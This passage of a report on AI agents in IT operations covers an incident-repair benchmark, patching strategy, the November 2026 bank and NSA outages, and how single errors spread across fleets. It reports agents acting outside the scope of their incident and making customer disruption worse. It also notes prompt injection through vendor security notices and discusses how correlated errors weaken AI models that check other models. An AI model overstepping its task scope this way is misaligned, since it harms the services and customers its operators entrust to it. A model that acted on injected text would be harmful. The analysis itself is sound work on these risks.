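Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI or GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI. The tenth, Runbook, followed fixed rules, such as rolling back a service when its error rate was high. The table gives averages over the three applications. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Kimi K2.5 and the second for GPT-5.6 Luna. Disruption is the number of customer requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number when nobody intervened.

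| Method | How it works | Score | Faults repaired | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group the alerts; a model diagnoses and plans repairs | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% | 92.1% / 84.5% |
| Runbook | Fixed rules only | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| ORBIT | An agent that keeps a record of open incidents between turns | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0% / 0% | 92.8% / 98.6% |
| ReAct | An agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0% | 86.9% / 100.8% |
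| RAG | One model call per turn, using retrieved logs and traces | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0% / 0% | 150.5% / 93.5% |
| OpsMem | A diagnosis method with added repair tools | 19.8 / 21.0 | 0% / 0% | 124.3% / 77.4% |
| COCA | A diagnosis method that also uses the source code | 19.6 / 28.0 | 2.3% / 1.1% | 132.3% / 87.6% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0% / 0% | 103.1% / 80.7% |
| Codex | OpenAI's coding agent | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% | 131.7% / 85.6% |
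| OpenSRE | An open-source repair agent | 3.7 / 8.3 | 0% / 0% | 99.7% / 92.5% |

The scores overstate how well the agents did the job. ORBIT scored about 26 with either model by grouping alerts, although it located almost no faults and changed nothing. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, completing one of 57 in a run with Kimi K2.5 and two of 59 in a run with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most methods did act, and more than half of their actions targeted a service that was faulty at the time, but they usually chose a remedy that didn't work. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions went to faults that it never repaired. As faults accumulated, ReAct went from filing about 4 incident reports per turn to more than 35, but it looked up only slightly more information.

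The order in which an agent tries repairs mattered in two runs with the same kind of fault, an update that pointed to the wrong version of a program. In one, Keep-agent identified the service and rolled it back three minutes after the fault appeared. Five minutes later the service had recovered, two minutes before the test software was due to remove the fault. In the other, Claude Code also found the right service, but first made two changes to settings that didn't help and attempted a third that the system rejected. It then rolled the service back two minutes before the fault was due to be removed, too late for the repair to take effect.

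Keep-agent's lead comes largely from using ordinary software to group alerts. RAG uses the same prompt and retrieved information, and also makes a single model call per turn, but leaves the grouping to the model. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent correlated 77.5% of faults and RAG 42.6%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 65.6% and 19.9%. As with booking meetings, a fixed procedure handled the regular part of the work better than a language model did. Keep-agent was also cheap, at $0.72 per run with Kimi K2.5, while Codex cost $4.45 and scored 8.1.

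Several methods seem to have left customers worse off than if nobody had intervened. With Kimi K2.5, RAG increased disruption by half, and Codex and COCA increased it by almost a third. ORBIT never changed anything, yet its runs had 1% to 7% less disruption than the runs without an agent, so part of the variation must be chance and small differences mean little. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs with Kimi K2.5 but had 24% more disruption. Either those few changes did a lot of damage or the measure varies by chance even more than ORBIT's results suggest. Tian and colleagues compared every method with only one recorded run without an agent for each application.

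Agents also changed things unrelated to the incident they were handling. ReAct took 35% of its actions outside the services that the fault could have affected when using GPT-5.6 Luna, and 22% when using Kimi K2.5. Five of the nine language-model methods took no such actions with at least one of the models, although some of them took very few actions at all. No method attempted a forbidden operation.

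### Why the two tests disagree

The headline score of 41.3 is mostly credit for grouping and locating, whereas SREGym's headline 78.5% is the rate of successful repairs. The gap between repair rates is far wider, at 78.5% against 2.4%.

Weaker models explain part of the gap between SREGym and SRE-Marathon. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models and kept each run below $8, reasoning that a company with many alerts would care about cost. Kimi K2.5 appears in both tests, which allows a rough check. On SREGym, Stratus completed the whole job in 54.8% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 27.4% with Kimi K2.5. A stronger model might therefore at least double the results on SRE-Marathon. But 27.4% is already far above any result on SRE-Marathon, so most of the gap must have other causes.

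Time is probably the largest. An agent gets about two turns during a fault that lasts four minutes. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that correlated many faults typically took two and a half to three minutes just to report one. In SREGym, agents had half an hour and ran 19 to 28 commands to gather information before first attempting a repair. Claude Code took almost 12 minutes on average to repair a problem there, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. At that speed, it would miss most of SRE-Marathon's deadlines even with only one fault to repair. Keep-agent's successful rollback took up to five minutes to take effect, so some of the shortest faults may have been impossible to repair in time.

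Repair rates also fell as the number of simultaneous faults rose. Tian and colleagues tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 in shorter runs where faults stayed until the end. The agent repaired half of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The share it correlated fell much less, from 80% to 73% and then 69%. The runs also differed in their schedules and in how often the agent got a turn, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the number of faults and how much from the time available. Even with five faults, ReAct completed all three stages for only 17% of faults, because it often repaired a fault without locating it correctly.

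SRE-Marathon also grades diagnoses more strictly than SREGym. A diagnosis must match a name on an accepted list, so an agent that describes the right cause in other words gets no credit. SREGym uses a language model, which can recognise a paraphrase. The stricter grading lowers the diagnosis scores but can't explain why repairs are so rare, because the repair rate counts any successful repair, whatever the diagnosis.

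The ranking of the ten methods is less certain than the finding that they repaired few faults, because each method had only one full run per application with each model. When Tian and colleagues ran ReAct on one of the shops with three different schedules of faults, it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0, so another schedule could easily reverse the order of methods with close scores. ReAct repaired at most about 5% of the faults in each of these three runs.

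Neither test reproduces an ordinary working day. Tian and colleagues designed SRE-Marathon's schedule to put agents under stress, and real faults seldom disappear after twelve minutes, so a repair that arrives after twenty would still be useful. SREGym makes the work easier than usual by announcing each problem and presenting it separately. A company's normal week is probably closer to SREGym, while a major outage, with many services failing and alerts arriving faster than anyone can read them, is closer to SRE-Marathon. Microsoft advises watching an agent for two to four weeks before letting it act alone, but unless a major outage occurs in that time, the team will be judging the agent on the easier work.

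## Patching and rebooting a fleet

Patching changes machines that are working, so a bad patch can break a healthy service. A repair agent, by contrast, usually works on a service that has already failed. But if the company leaves a security flaw unpatched, it risks an attack.

### From a newly found flaw to a fixed machine

Souppaya and Scarfone treat patching as preventive maintenance in their *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), written for NIST, the US standards institute. They advise organisations to group machines with similar needs and decide in advance how to handle routine patching, emergency patching, emergency measures that reduce the danger before a patch is ready, and machines that cannot be patched in each group. They recommend planning ahead because no organisation has the time or expertise to assess every new flaw separately. An AI agent might make such assessments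 practical, but an organisation would still need to know how often they are right.

Patching starts when the company learns of a flaw. Software makers publish notices about flaws in their products, and most flaws get an entry in a public catalogue. A simple program can match those entries against a list of the products the company uses. An agent can also read the notice and work out, for example, that the flaw matters only when an optional feature is on. But the notice is text from outside the company, so it could contain a prompt injection, just as a calendar invitation can.

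The company then has to find the affected machines. Inventory software does most of this by comparing the version numbers of installed programs with the versions that have the flaw, but it often misses software inside other software. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging component Log4j in December 2021, many companies didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. An agent can search code and build files for such a component and trace a forgotten server to the team that runs it, but it can't patch a machine that appears in no record.

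The next step is to rank the flaws, because no company can fix everything at once. One factor is the severity score, which runs from 0 to 10 and describes how much damage a flaw could do in general. Another is whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a catalogue of those that they have. The third is exposure, meaning how easily an attacker could reach the machine. A flaw that scores 7.5 on the customers' login page needs attention today if attackers are using it, even if that means leaving a 9.8 on an isolated test computer until later.

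A fixed rule can combine the three. An agent could also judge exposure from the network's settings, but it might rank the same flaw differently from one day to the next. A sensible compromise is to set a fixed minimum priority, so that a flaw under active attack on a public server always counts as an emergency, whatever the agent concludes.

Testing means installing the patch on a few machines that resemble the real ones and checking that they still work. Automated checks can start the main programs, log in and process a sample payment, but they catch only the problems that somebody thought to check for. An agent could read what the patch changes, find programs that depend on the changed part, and write new checks for them. Better analysis would help most at this step. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who heads InstaLILY AI, says that an AI system may find a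 flaw in seconds without identifying what else will break when someone fixes it. He adds that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems that the patch will affect.

Patches and reboots are mostly scheduled for fixed maintenance hours, such as Sunday from two to four in the morning. An agent could account for things a fixed schedule doesn't, such as a payroll job that has overrun or an office that works on Sundays.

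An AI agent is useful mainly when installations fail, because a control plane can already send the same package to 20,000 laptops the same way every time. If 2% of the installations fail, 400 laptops need attention, some because the disk is full and others because another program is blocking the update. A technician might need a week to go through them.

Finally, someone must verify that the patch works. Software can check version numbers across the fleet in minutes, but a correct version number is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because the old program may still be running in memory after the new files are on the disk. The patch may also have reset a security setting, a side effect that Souppaya and Scarfone warn about. An agent can look for such side effects and compare the service's error rate before and after the patch. It shouldn't be the only check on its own work, since a misunderstanding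 that led it to install the wrong patch could also lead it to approve the result.

### Why a reboot is a separate decision

A patched web browser loads its new code when it is closed and reopened, but a change to the core of the operating system usually requires a reboot of the whole computer. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore treat the restart as a separate part of deployment, after installation. A company can install a patch at noon, when staff are available to deal with problems, and reboot at midnight, but the patch doesn't protect its computers until they reboot.

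The most obvious drawback of a reboot is lost work. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows avoids automatic restarts during the user's active hours, but an administrator can set a deadline, followed by a grace period of up to seven days. After that, the computer restarts even if the user is in the middle of something. This fixed rule is predictable and gives the employee with the long calculation several days to finish, but it can't distinguish her calculation from a web page that somebody left open. An agent could tell the difference or ask her.

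Many databases run on a cluster, a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. If the connection between the servers fails, two parts of the cluster might accept conflicting changes. To prevent this, the cluster keeps working only while more than half of its servers can communicate. A cluster of five needs three, so an agent can safely restart two at once for a patch if all five are working. If one has already failed because of a broken disk, the same restarts leave only two running, and the database stops.

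Ordinary software can patch and reboot a fleet well. Microsoft's Cluster-Aware Updating handles one server at a time. It moves the server's work to the others, installs the patch, restarts the server if necessary, and returns the work. An administrator can require every server to be online before the process begins. A company would be wise to let an agent start this procedure but not let it send its own restart commands instead. The procedure can't protect two clusters that depend on each other if nobody has recorded the dependency, so an agent would be more useful searching for such dependencies than sending restarts.

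Some machines don't return to service after a reboot. A laptop with an encrypted disk may require a recovery key that its user doesn't have. A server that has run for two years may have a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur. For example, an engineer may have corrected a network setting in the running system but not in the file that the server reads when it starts. The reboot restores the wrong setting, and the server loses its network connection. The patch may not have caused the failure, in which case removing it won't help. If only one laptop in 200 fails to start, an organisation with 20,000 laptops will have 100 employees who can't work in the morning. A technician may have to visit each machine, because the control plane can't reach a computer that hasn't started.

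Companies can avoid some reboots with hotpatching, which changes a running program's code in memory. Microsoft offers this for recent business versions of Windows 11 and some Windows servers. Its documentation describes a quarterly cycle. In January, April, July and October, enrolled machines receive a full update, called a baseline, and must restart. In the two months after each baseline, they receive security fixes that take effect without a restart. If all goes to plan, a machine reboots for Windows updates four times a year instead of twelve.

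Hotpatches cover security fixes to Windows itself. Other improvements to Windows, updates to Microsoft's .NET software, and new drivers and firmware (the software built into hardware) can still require a restart. Microsoft may also issue an unplanned baseline, which requires a restart, if it can't deliver an urgent fix as a hotpatch. The company may then have little time to plan. Removing a faulty hotpatch from a Windows 11 computer also requires a restart. If an agent installs a hotpatch without asking, because installing it doesn't require a restart, the company may still face 20,000 restarts if the patch is faulty.

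### Waiting and acting

We can compare the expected costs of patching now and testing first. If λ is the chance on any one day that an attacker exploits the flaw against this company, and L is the resulting loss, then waiting t days has an expected cost of about λ × t × L. If p is the chance that the patch breaks something, and B is the resulting cost, then testing reduces p and saves B multiplied by that reduction.

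As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.2%, L is $5 million and B is $2 million, and that five days of testing would cut p from 3% to 1%. Waiting costs 0.002 × 5 × $5 million, or $50,000, while testing saves 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000, so the company should patch at once. If λ is half as large, waiting costs $25,000, which is less than testing saves, so the company should test first.

The two options have the same expected cost when λ is 0.16%. Few companies could estimate the daily chance of an attack precisely enough to distinguish 0.16% from 0.2%, so the formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing between the options. Comparing more than two options also helps. The first day of testing usually finds the most obvious problems. If one day cuts p from 3% to 1.5%, and four more days cut it only to 1%, the expected costs are as follows.

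| Plan | Attack while waiting (λ = 0.2%) | Faulty patch | Total | Total if λ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Test for one day | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 |
| Test for five days | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $45,000 |

One day of testing is best at either value of λ. An agent that could do five days' worth of testing in one day would reduce the total cost at the higher value to $30,000, half that of patching immediately. On these numbers, companies gain more by using AI to test faster than by using it to skip the tests.

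Administrators can also reduce λ without installing anything, for example by blocking access to the vulnerable program from the internet or switching off the feature that contains the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone include these emergency measures among the four situations. If such a measure halves λ in the example, the company can justify the five days of testing, provided the measure costs less than it saves.

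Two simplifications in the formula favour waiting. It treats λ as constant, but a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so the danger can rise soon after release. It also leaves out the harm to customers whose data an attacker steals, unless the company includes that in L. A third simplification, treating the cost B as fixed, favours neither waiting nor patching immediately. B depends on how many machines receive the patch together, so it is largest when an agent patches the whole fleet overnight, and a company can reduce it by starting with a small group.

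### The volume of patches in 2026

Companies now face this choice much more often. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) notes that this was more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year. October is also a baseline month, so even computers enrolled in hotpatching had to restart for the Windows fixes.

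Microsoft combines the fixes for each version of Windows into one cumulative update, so an administrator doesn't have to install 1,400 separate patches. This saves work but makes it harder to decide when to install the update, because the company can't install an urgent fix and leave a risky one for later. The most dangerous flaw that the update fixes determines how urgently the company needs it, but every change in the update adds to the chance that something breaks.

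The growth extends beyond Microsoft. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 in 2026.

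The invented λ, a daily chance of 0.2%, amounts to about 1% over five days for a single company. VulnCheck's 1.4% is the share of flaws that attackers exploit against anyone, so the average flaw must be far less dangerous to any particular company than the one in the example. Most patches can wait for proper tests, though a few need to be installed the same day. A company that responds to the larger total by rushing every patch repeatedly risks installing a faulty one, mostly to close flaws that nobody would have exploited.

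Companies have reason to rush anyway, since they learn only afterwards which flaws were in the 1.4%. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.

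Steinhauer expects the volume to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding new flaws, according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). The backlog supports Calvin's view, at least in the near term. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Companies have yet to receive many of the patches they will have to install.

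### The bank and NSA outages of November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of customers had trouble using their accounts at several large US banks and sending money through the payment service Zelle. JPMorgan Chase said the cause was a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises and was "not cyber-related". Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) reported in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services. Veiga (2026) explained in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* that those banks' customers could still see delays when a payment involved a Chase account. But Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. If Bussewitz and Sweet are right about Monday, a fault at one bank could explain the trouble at all of them.

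The next day, a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was offline. The NSA called this a temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance and said its most important capabilities still worked. It gave no details of the cause or extent of the disruption (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

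On 18 November, The Washington Sun reported a different explanation, based on three anonymous sources familiar with the conversations. It said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix flaws found by AI. In the passage Slashdot reproduces, a congressional official says that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages.

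Others gave much the same explanation under their own names. On 17 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed outages, including the NSA's, on security patches that followed the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). On 22 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that patches had caused the previous week's glitch, and he named J.P. Morgan (CBS News, 2026, *Transcript*). Two days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

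Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check based on the organisations' first explanations, rated the Washington Sun's central claim misleading. It rated two implied claims unproven: that rushed AI-driven patching had caused the whole wave of outages, and that officials were franker in private than in public. It concluded that the explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose air traffic system had failed the previous Friday, contradicted the anonymous account. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also told reporters that the recent incidents were distinct and had different causes.

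The contradiction is weaker than Crosscheck suggests. Installing patches is a normal part of scheduled maintenance, and a software bug may come from a patch. "Not cyber-related" is harder to reconcile with a security patch, but JPMorgan's spokesman may only have meant that nobody had attacked the bank. Rubio's remark is also compatible with patching, since two organisations can install different patches that fail for different reasons. Crosscheck also published its verdicts before Bessent and Moynihan spoke, though a day after Clayton did.

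The patching explanation is now probably the better one for the NSA, because Clayton, who leads the intelligence community that includes the agency, gave it publicly. The case is less certain for JPMorgan. Bessent named the bank, but he doesn't run its computers. Moynihan runs a competitor, Bank of America, and his direct knowledge of the pressure there doesn't tell him what failed at Chase. In July he had already described the faster pace at which banks would have to deal with flaws, in Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026).

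The accounts also disagree about how patches would have caused the trouble. The Washington Sun's sources said the fixes temporarily overwhelmed the systems, which suggests too many changes at once. Clayton and Bessent spoke of patches causing the faults, which could mean that a single patch was bad. Limiting simultaneous changes would help prevent another outage in the first case, while better tests would help more in the second. Clayton expects further outages as organisations replace ageing systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chief of US intelligence, Jay Clayton, predicts more tech outages*.

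### Who or what installed the patches

None of these statements establishes that an AI agent caused an outage. Tangermann (2026) headlined the story *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but attributed the outages to updates that organisations had installed to defend against AI-assisted attacks. The phrase "AI-driven patches" invites this confusion because it could mean that AI found the flaw, wrote the fix, recommended installing it, or installed it. The public evidence supports the first of these. Finding a flaw changes nothing on the bank's computers, and a person using an ordinary control plane can install the resulting patch badly with no AI involved in that step.

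Moynihan's reference to real-time AI patching comes closest to describing an agent at work. But it could equally mean that people are patching quickly because AI keeps finding flaws, which fits better with a bank that has assigned 4,000 people to the job. The staffing figure still doesn't show who or what sent the final command. Forlini also found it hard to determine how responsibility was divided between people and AI. A person may have approved the changes without checking them properly, but it isn't clear what information an AI tool had given that person about the changes' urgency or effects.

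Microsoft said it had no indication that AI agents caused its outage on 12 November, as Veiga reported. JPMorgan's spokesman and the NSA didn't address the question in their statements. Both organisations can probably answer it from their records, because a control plane normally logs which account sent each instruction and when. But if an agent was using an administrator's account, the log may show only the administrator's name.

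## How one error spreads

One wrong decision can harm a whole organisation in four ways. A single command can reach many machines, and a single judgement can apply in many places. Work can also move from failed machines to healthy ones and overload them, and automatic recovery can repeat or worsen a fault. All four can happen without AI. No AI agent caused CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 or the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, but both spread through the kinds of system that companies now let agents operate.

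### One command, many machines

When an agent sends a harmful instruction through a control plane, the damage is roughly:

Machines damaged = machines changed per minute × minutes until someone stops it

If a control plane changes 200 machines a minute, an error that runs for 30 minutes damages 6,000 machines, and stopping it after ten minutes would limit the damage to 2,000. But if the control plane can change 5,000 machines a minute, the error reaches all of a 20,000-machine fleet in four minutes, so stopping it after ten is too late. A company with a fast control plane therefore has to watch it closely and also slow it down, for example by releasing changes in stages.

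It can easily take 30 minutes for an administrator to cancel the agent's instruction. Users might take 15 minutes to report that their laptops won't start, and the administrator might take another 15 to connect the reports with the instruction and cancel it.

Repairs take far longer because people often have to do them by hand. Ten technicians who each spend 15 minutes on a machine can repair 40 an hour. They would need 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, to repair what the agent damaged in half an hour.

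Rolling out a change slowly doesn't help much against a latent defect. Suppose an agent changes a setting that does no harm until a machine restarts, and nobody restarts anything for three months. Even at ten an hour, the agent will have changed all 20,000 machines after 83 days, before the first one fails.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file of detection settings to Falcon's sensor, the program that runs on each customer's machines, and Windows computers began to crash, while Macs and Linux machines kept working. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) lists timestamps of 04:09 UTC for the faulty file and 05:27 for its replacement, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers.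 If they all received the file in those 78 minutes, it reached about 109,000 a minute.

The crash happened because the new file required the sensor to check 21 pieces of information, but the sensor had only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but it failed to catch the mismatch.

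CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind. Many customers had taken this precaution, but it didn't apply to the faulty file, which was not part of a sensor release, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. A company that had stayed two versions behind could still receive the file within minutes.

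Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Some kept crashing before they could download the replacement. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after an error that had lasted little more than an hour.

On 25 July, CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and it prepared the same correction for older versions. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes stricter checks on new files and deployment rings, in which a change goes to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger groups.

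A company that controls one route to its machines may have left another open, and AI agents can add such routes. Even if the company carefully tests each new version of an agent's software, the supplier might replace the language model behind it, or an administrator might edit its standing instructions. Either change could alter how the agent treats every machine on the same day.

### One judgement in fifty places

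Suppose a company has 50 offices, and an administrator in each decides whether a patch is safe to install there. Each administrator has a 1% chance of making a mistake that stops the office working, and their mistakes are independent. The company then replaces them with one agent that decides for every office. The agent has only a 0.5% chance of making such a mistake, but when it does, all 50 offices stop working.

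| | 50 administrators | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed offices | 50 × 1% = 0.5 | 50 × 0.5% = 0.25 |
| Chance that no office fails | 60.5% | 99.5% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | Practically zero (0.01 to the power of 50) | 0.5% |

The agent halves the expected number of failures, and most of its patches cause none. A company that watched both arrangements for a few months would probably prefer the agent. But if the company installs a patch every week, and the agent's errors are independent from week to week, there is a 23% chance that all 50 offices will fail together at least once in a year.

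Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to lose all 50 offices than to lose one. If losing all 50 does 50 times as much damage, the agent is better, because it halves the expected damage. But the damage can be greater than that, because working offices can take a failed office's calls and lend it technicians, and none can do so when they all fail together. On these numbers, the agent becomes the worse choice if losing all 50 does more than 100 times as much damage as losing one.

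The agent's error is a common-cause failure, the simultaneous failure of many parts for one shared reason. Human administrators can cause these too, because they read the same supplier's notice and may use the same testing tool. On 19 July 2024, systems failed at the same time at thousands of companies with separate IT departments because the companies had bought the same product. The 50 administrators are therefore not fully independent.

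Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If β is 10% for the administrators, they have a 0.1% chance (10% of 1%) of all failing together. The agent's 0.5% is five times as high, a much smaller gap than if the administrators' mistakes were independent. If half of their mistakes come from shared causes, the two chances are equal, and the agent is better overall.

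### Whether different models make different mistakes

A company might try to restore some independence by having a second AI model check the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent errs 0.5% of the time and the checker overlooks one error in ten. A wrong decision then gets through 0.05% of the time. But if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker might overlook six errors in ten, and a wrong decision would get through 0.3% of the time.

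Models tend to share mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that scored résumés. On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both chose a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they matched 97% of the time. A high rate is expected for this pair, because one appears to be a version of the other's design that also handles images. A company that buys agents from two suppliers may get agents built on models as closely related as these.

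Some models with no such obvious connection also made unexpectedly similar errors. More accurate models shared more of their errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. A company that buys the two best models so that each can catch the other's mistakes may therefore catch fewer than it hopes. If the pattern holds, newer models will share more errors as they become more accurate.

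However, the matching rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. They exclude questions where the second model was right and could have corrected the first, so they don't show how many errors a checker would miss. An agent repairing a service can also make many more kinds of mistake than a multiple-choice test allows. Even so, two agents can make the same mistake. In SREGym, Claude Code and Stratus gave the same wrong diagnosis of the disk fault, so a vote between them would have confirmed it, although they may have erred alike because they used the same Claude model.

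Adding more models may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of panels of AI judges with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how nine votes can be worth only two:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but as only two independent judges if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would count as only 2.3.

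A different kind of checker may therefore be more useful than another language model. A program that prevents the agent from restarting more than one server in a cluster at a time can have its own faults, but it is unlikely to repeat the agent's misdiagnosis.

### Load that moves to healthy machines

Companies use several servers for the same job so that the others can take over when one fails. This works only while the others have spare capacity. Suppose ten servers each run at 75% of their capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 83%, and if a second fails, the remaining eight rise to 94%. After a third failure, the last seven would have to run at 107%, so they would fail from overload even though they had no faults.

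Microsoft 365 failed in much this way on 12 November 2026. Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other Microsoft services pass through a large group of gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version of 20 November, attributes the outage to a latent defect in the version of Windows on Exchange Online's gateways. It lists three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and use in North America was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the servers would have coped with all three at once.

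Microsoft introduced the defect in July with a fix for these servers. According to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, the fault was lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use certain data at a time, while the others wait. Under some loads, so many parts competed for locks that a server used up its processing power and memory and stopped responding.

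Contention gets worse on newer machines with more cores, the processor units that work in parallel. Microsoft's lab tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, and their mix of traffic differed from real use. The fix passed these tests, went through Microsoft's usual gradual release, and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft first reported that nearly 14% of capacity was missing because of an unrelated issue the day before, but its final report attributes the reduction to planned maintenance. This makes the case more instructive, because organisations choose to do maintenance. The people or software that scheduled it could have left enough capacity by every normal calculation and still helped to start the outage.

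As an invented example, suppose 100 gateway servers normally carry enough traffic to fill 60. With 14 out for maintenance, the other 86 run at 70% of capacity. If Teams adds ten servers' worth of traffic and the American peak adds six, they run at 88%, which they can normally handle. But if a defect freezes any server above 85%, some will freeze, and each one that does will push the others further over the limit.

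The times of the main events below come from buckleyPLANET, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which follows the final report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Software automatically moves Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 01:07 to 16:00 | Load rises gradually; isolated servers fail, and automatic measures make up for them |
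| 16:03 | Monitoring detects a rise in users' connection problems |
| 16:20 | The outage officially begins |
| 19:00 | Microsoft pauses all other deployments and configuration changes |
| 19:20 | Microsoft works out that failed servers are passing their load to the remaining ones |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to install corrected code |
| 14:17 | Email in web browsers works normally worldwide |
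| 16:10 | The disruption to users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The failure spread through the gateway in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides its capacity into separate units with barriers between them, but another fault stopped the barriers from containing the failure. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move off the gateway, but Exchange Online was too large, so email stayed down longest.

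The outage disrupted hospitals, police departments, schools and government systems in Japan, according to news reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). It also disabled Copilot and kept administrators out of parts of Intune. A company that relied on Microsoft's agents to respond could have lost both its email and those agents to the same outage.

Microsoft said that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", and no agent moved the Teams traffic or restarted the servers. But companies now let repair agents do both, and an agent that checked the gateway's spare capacity that morning would probably have found no problem.

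### Recovery that repeats the fault

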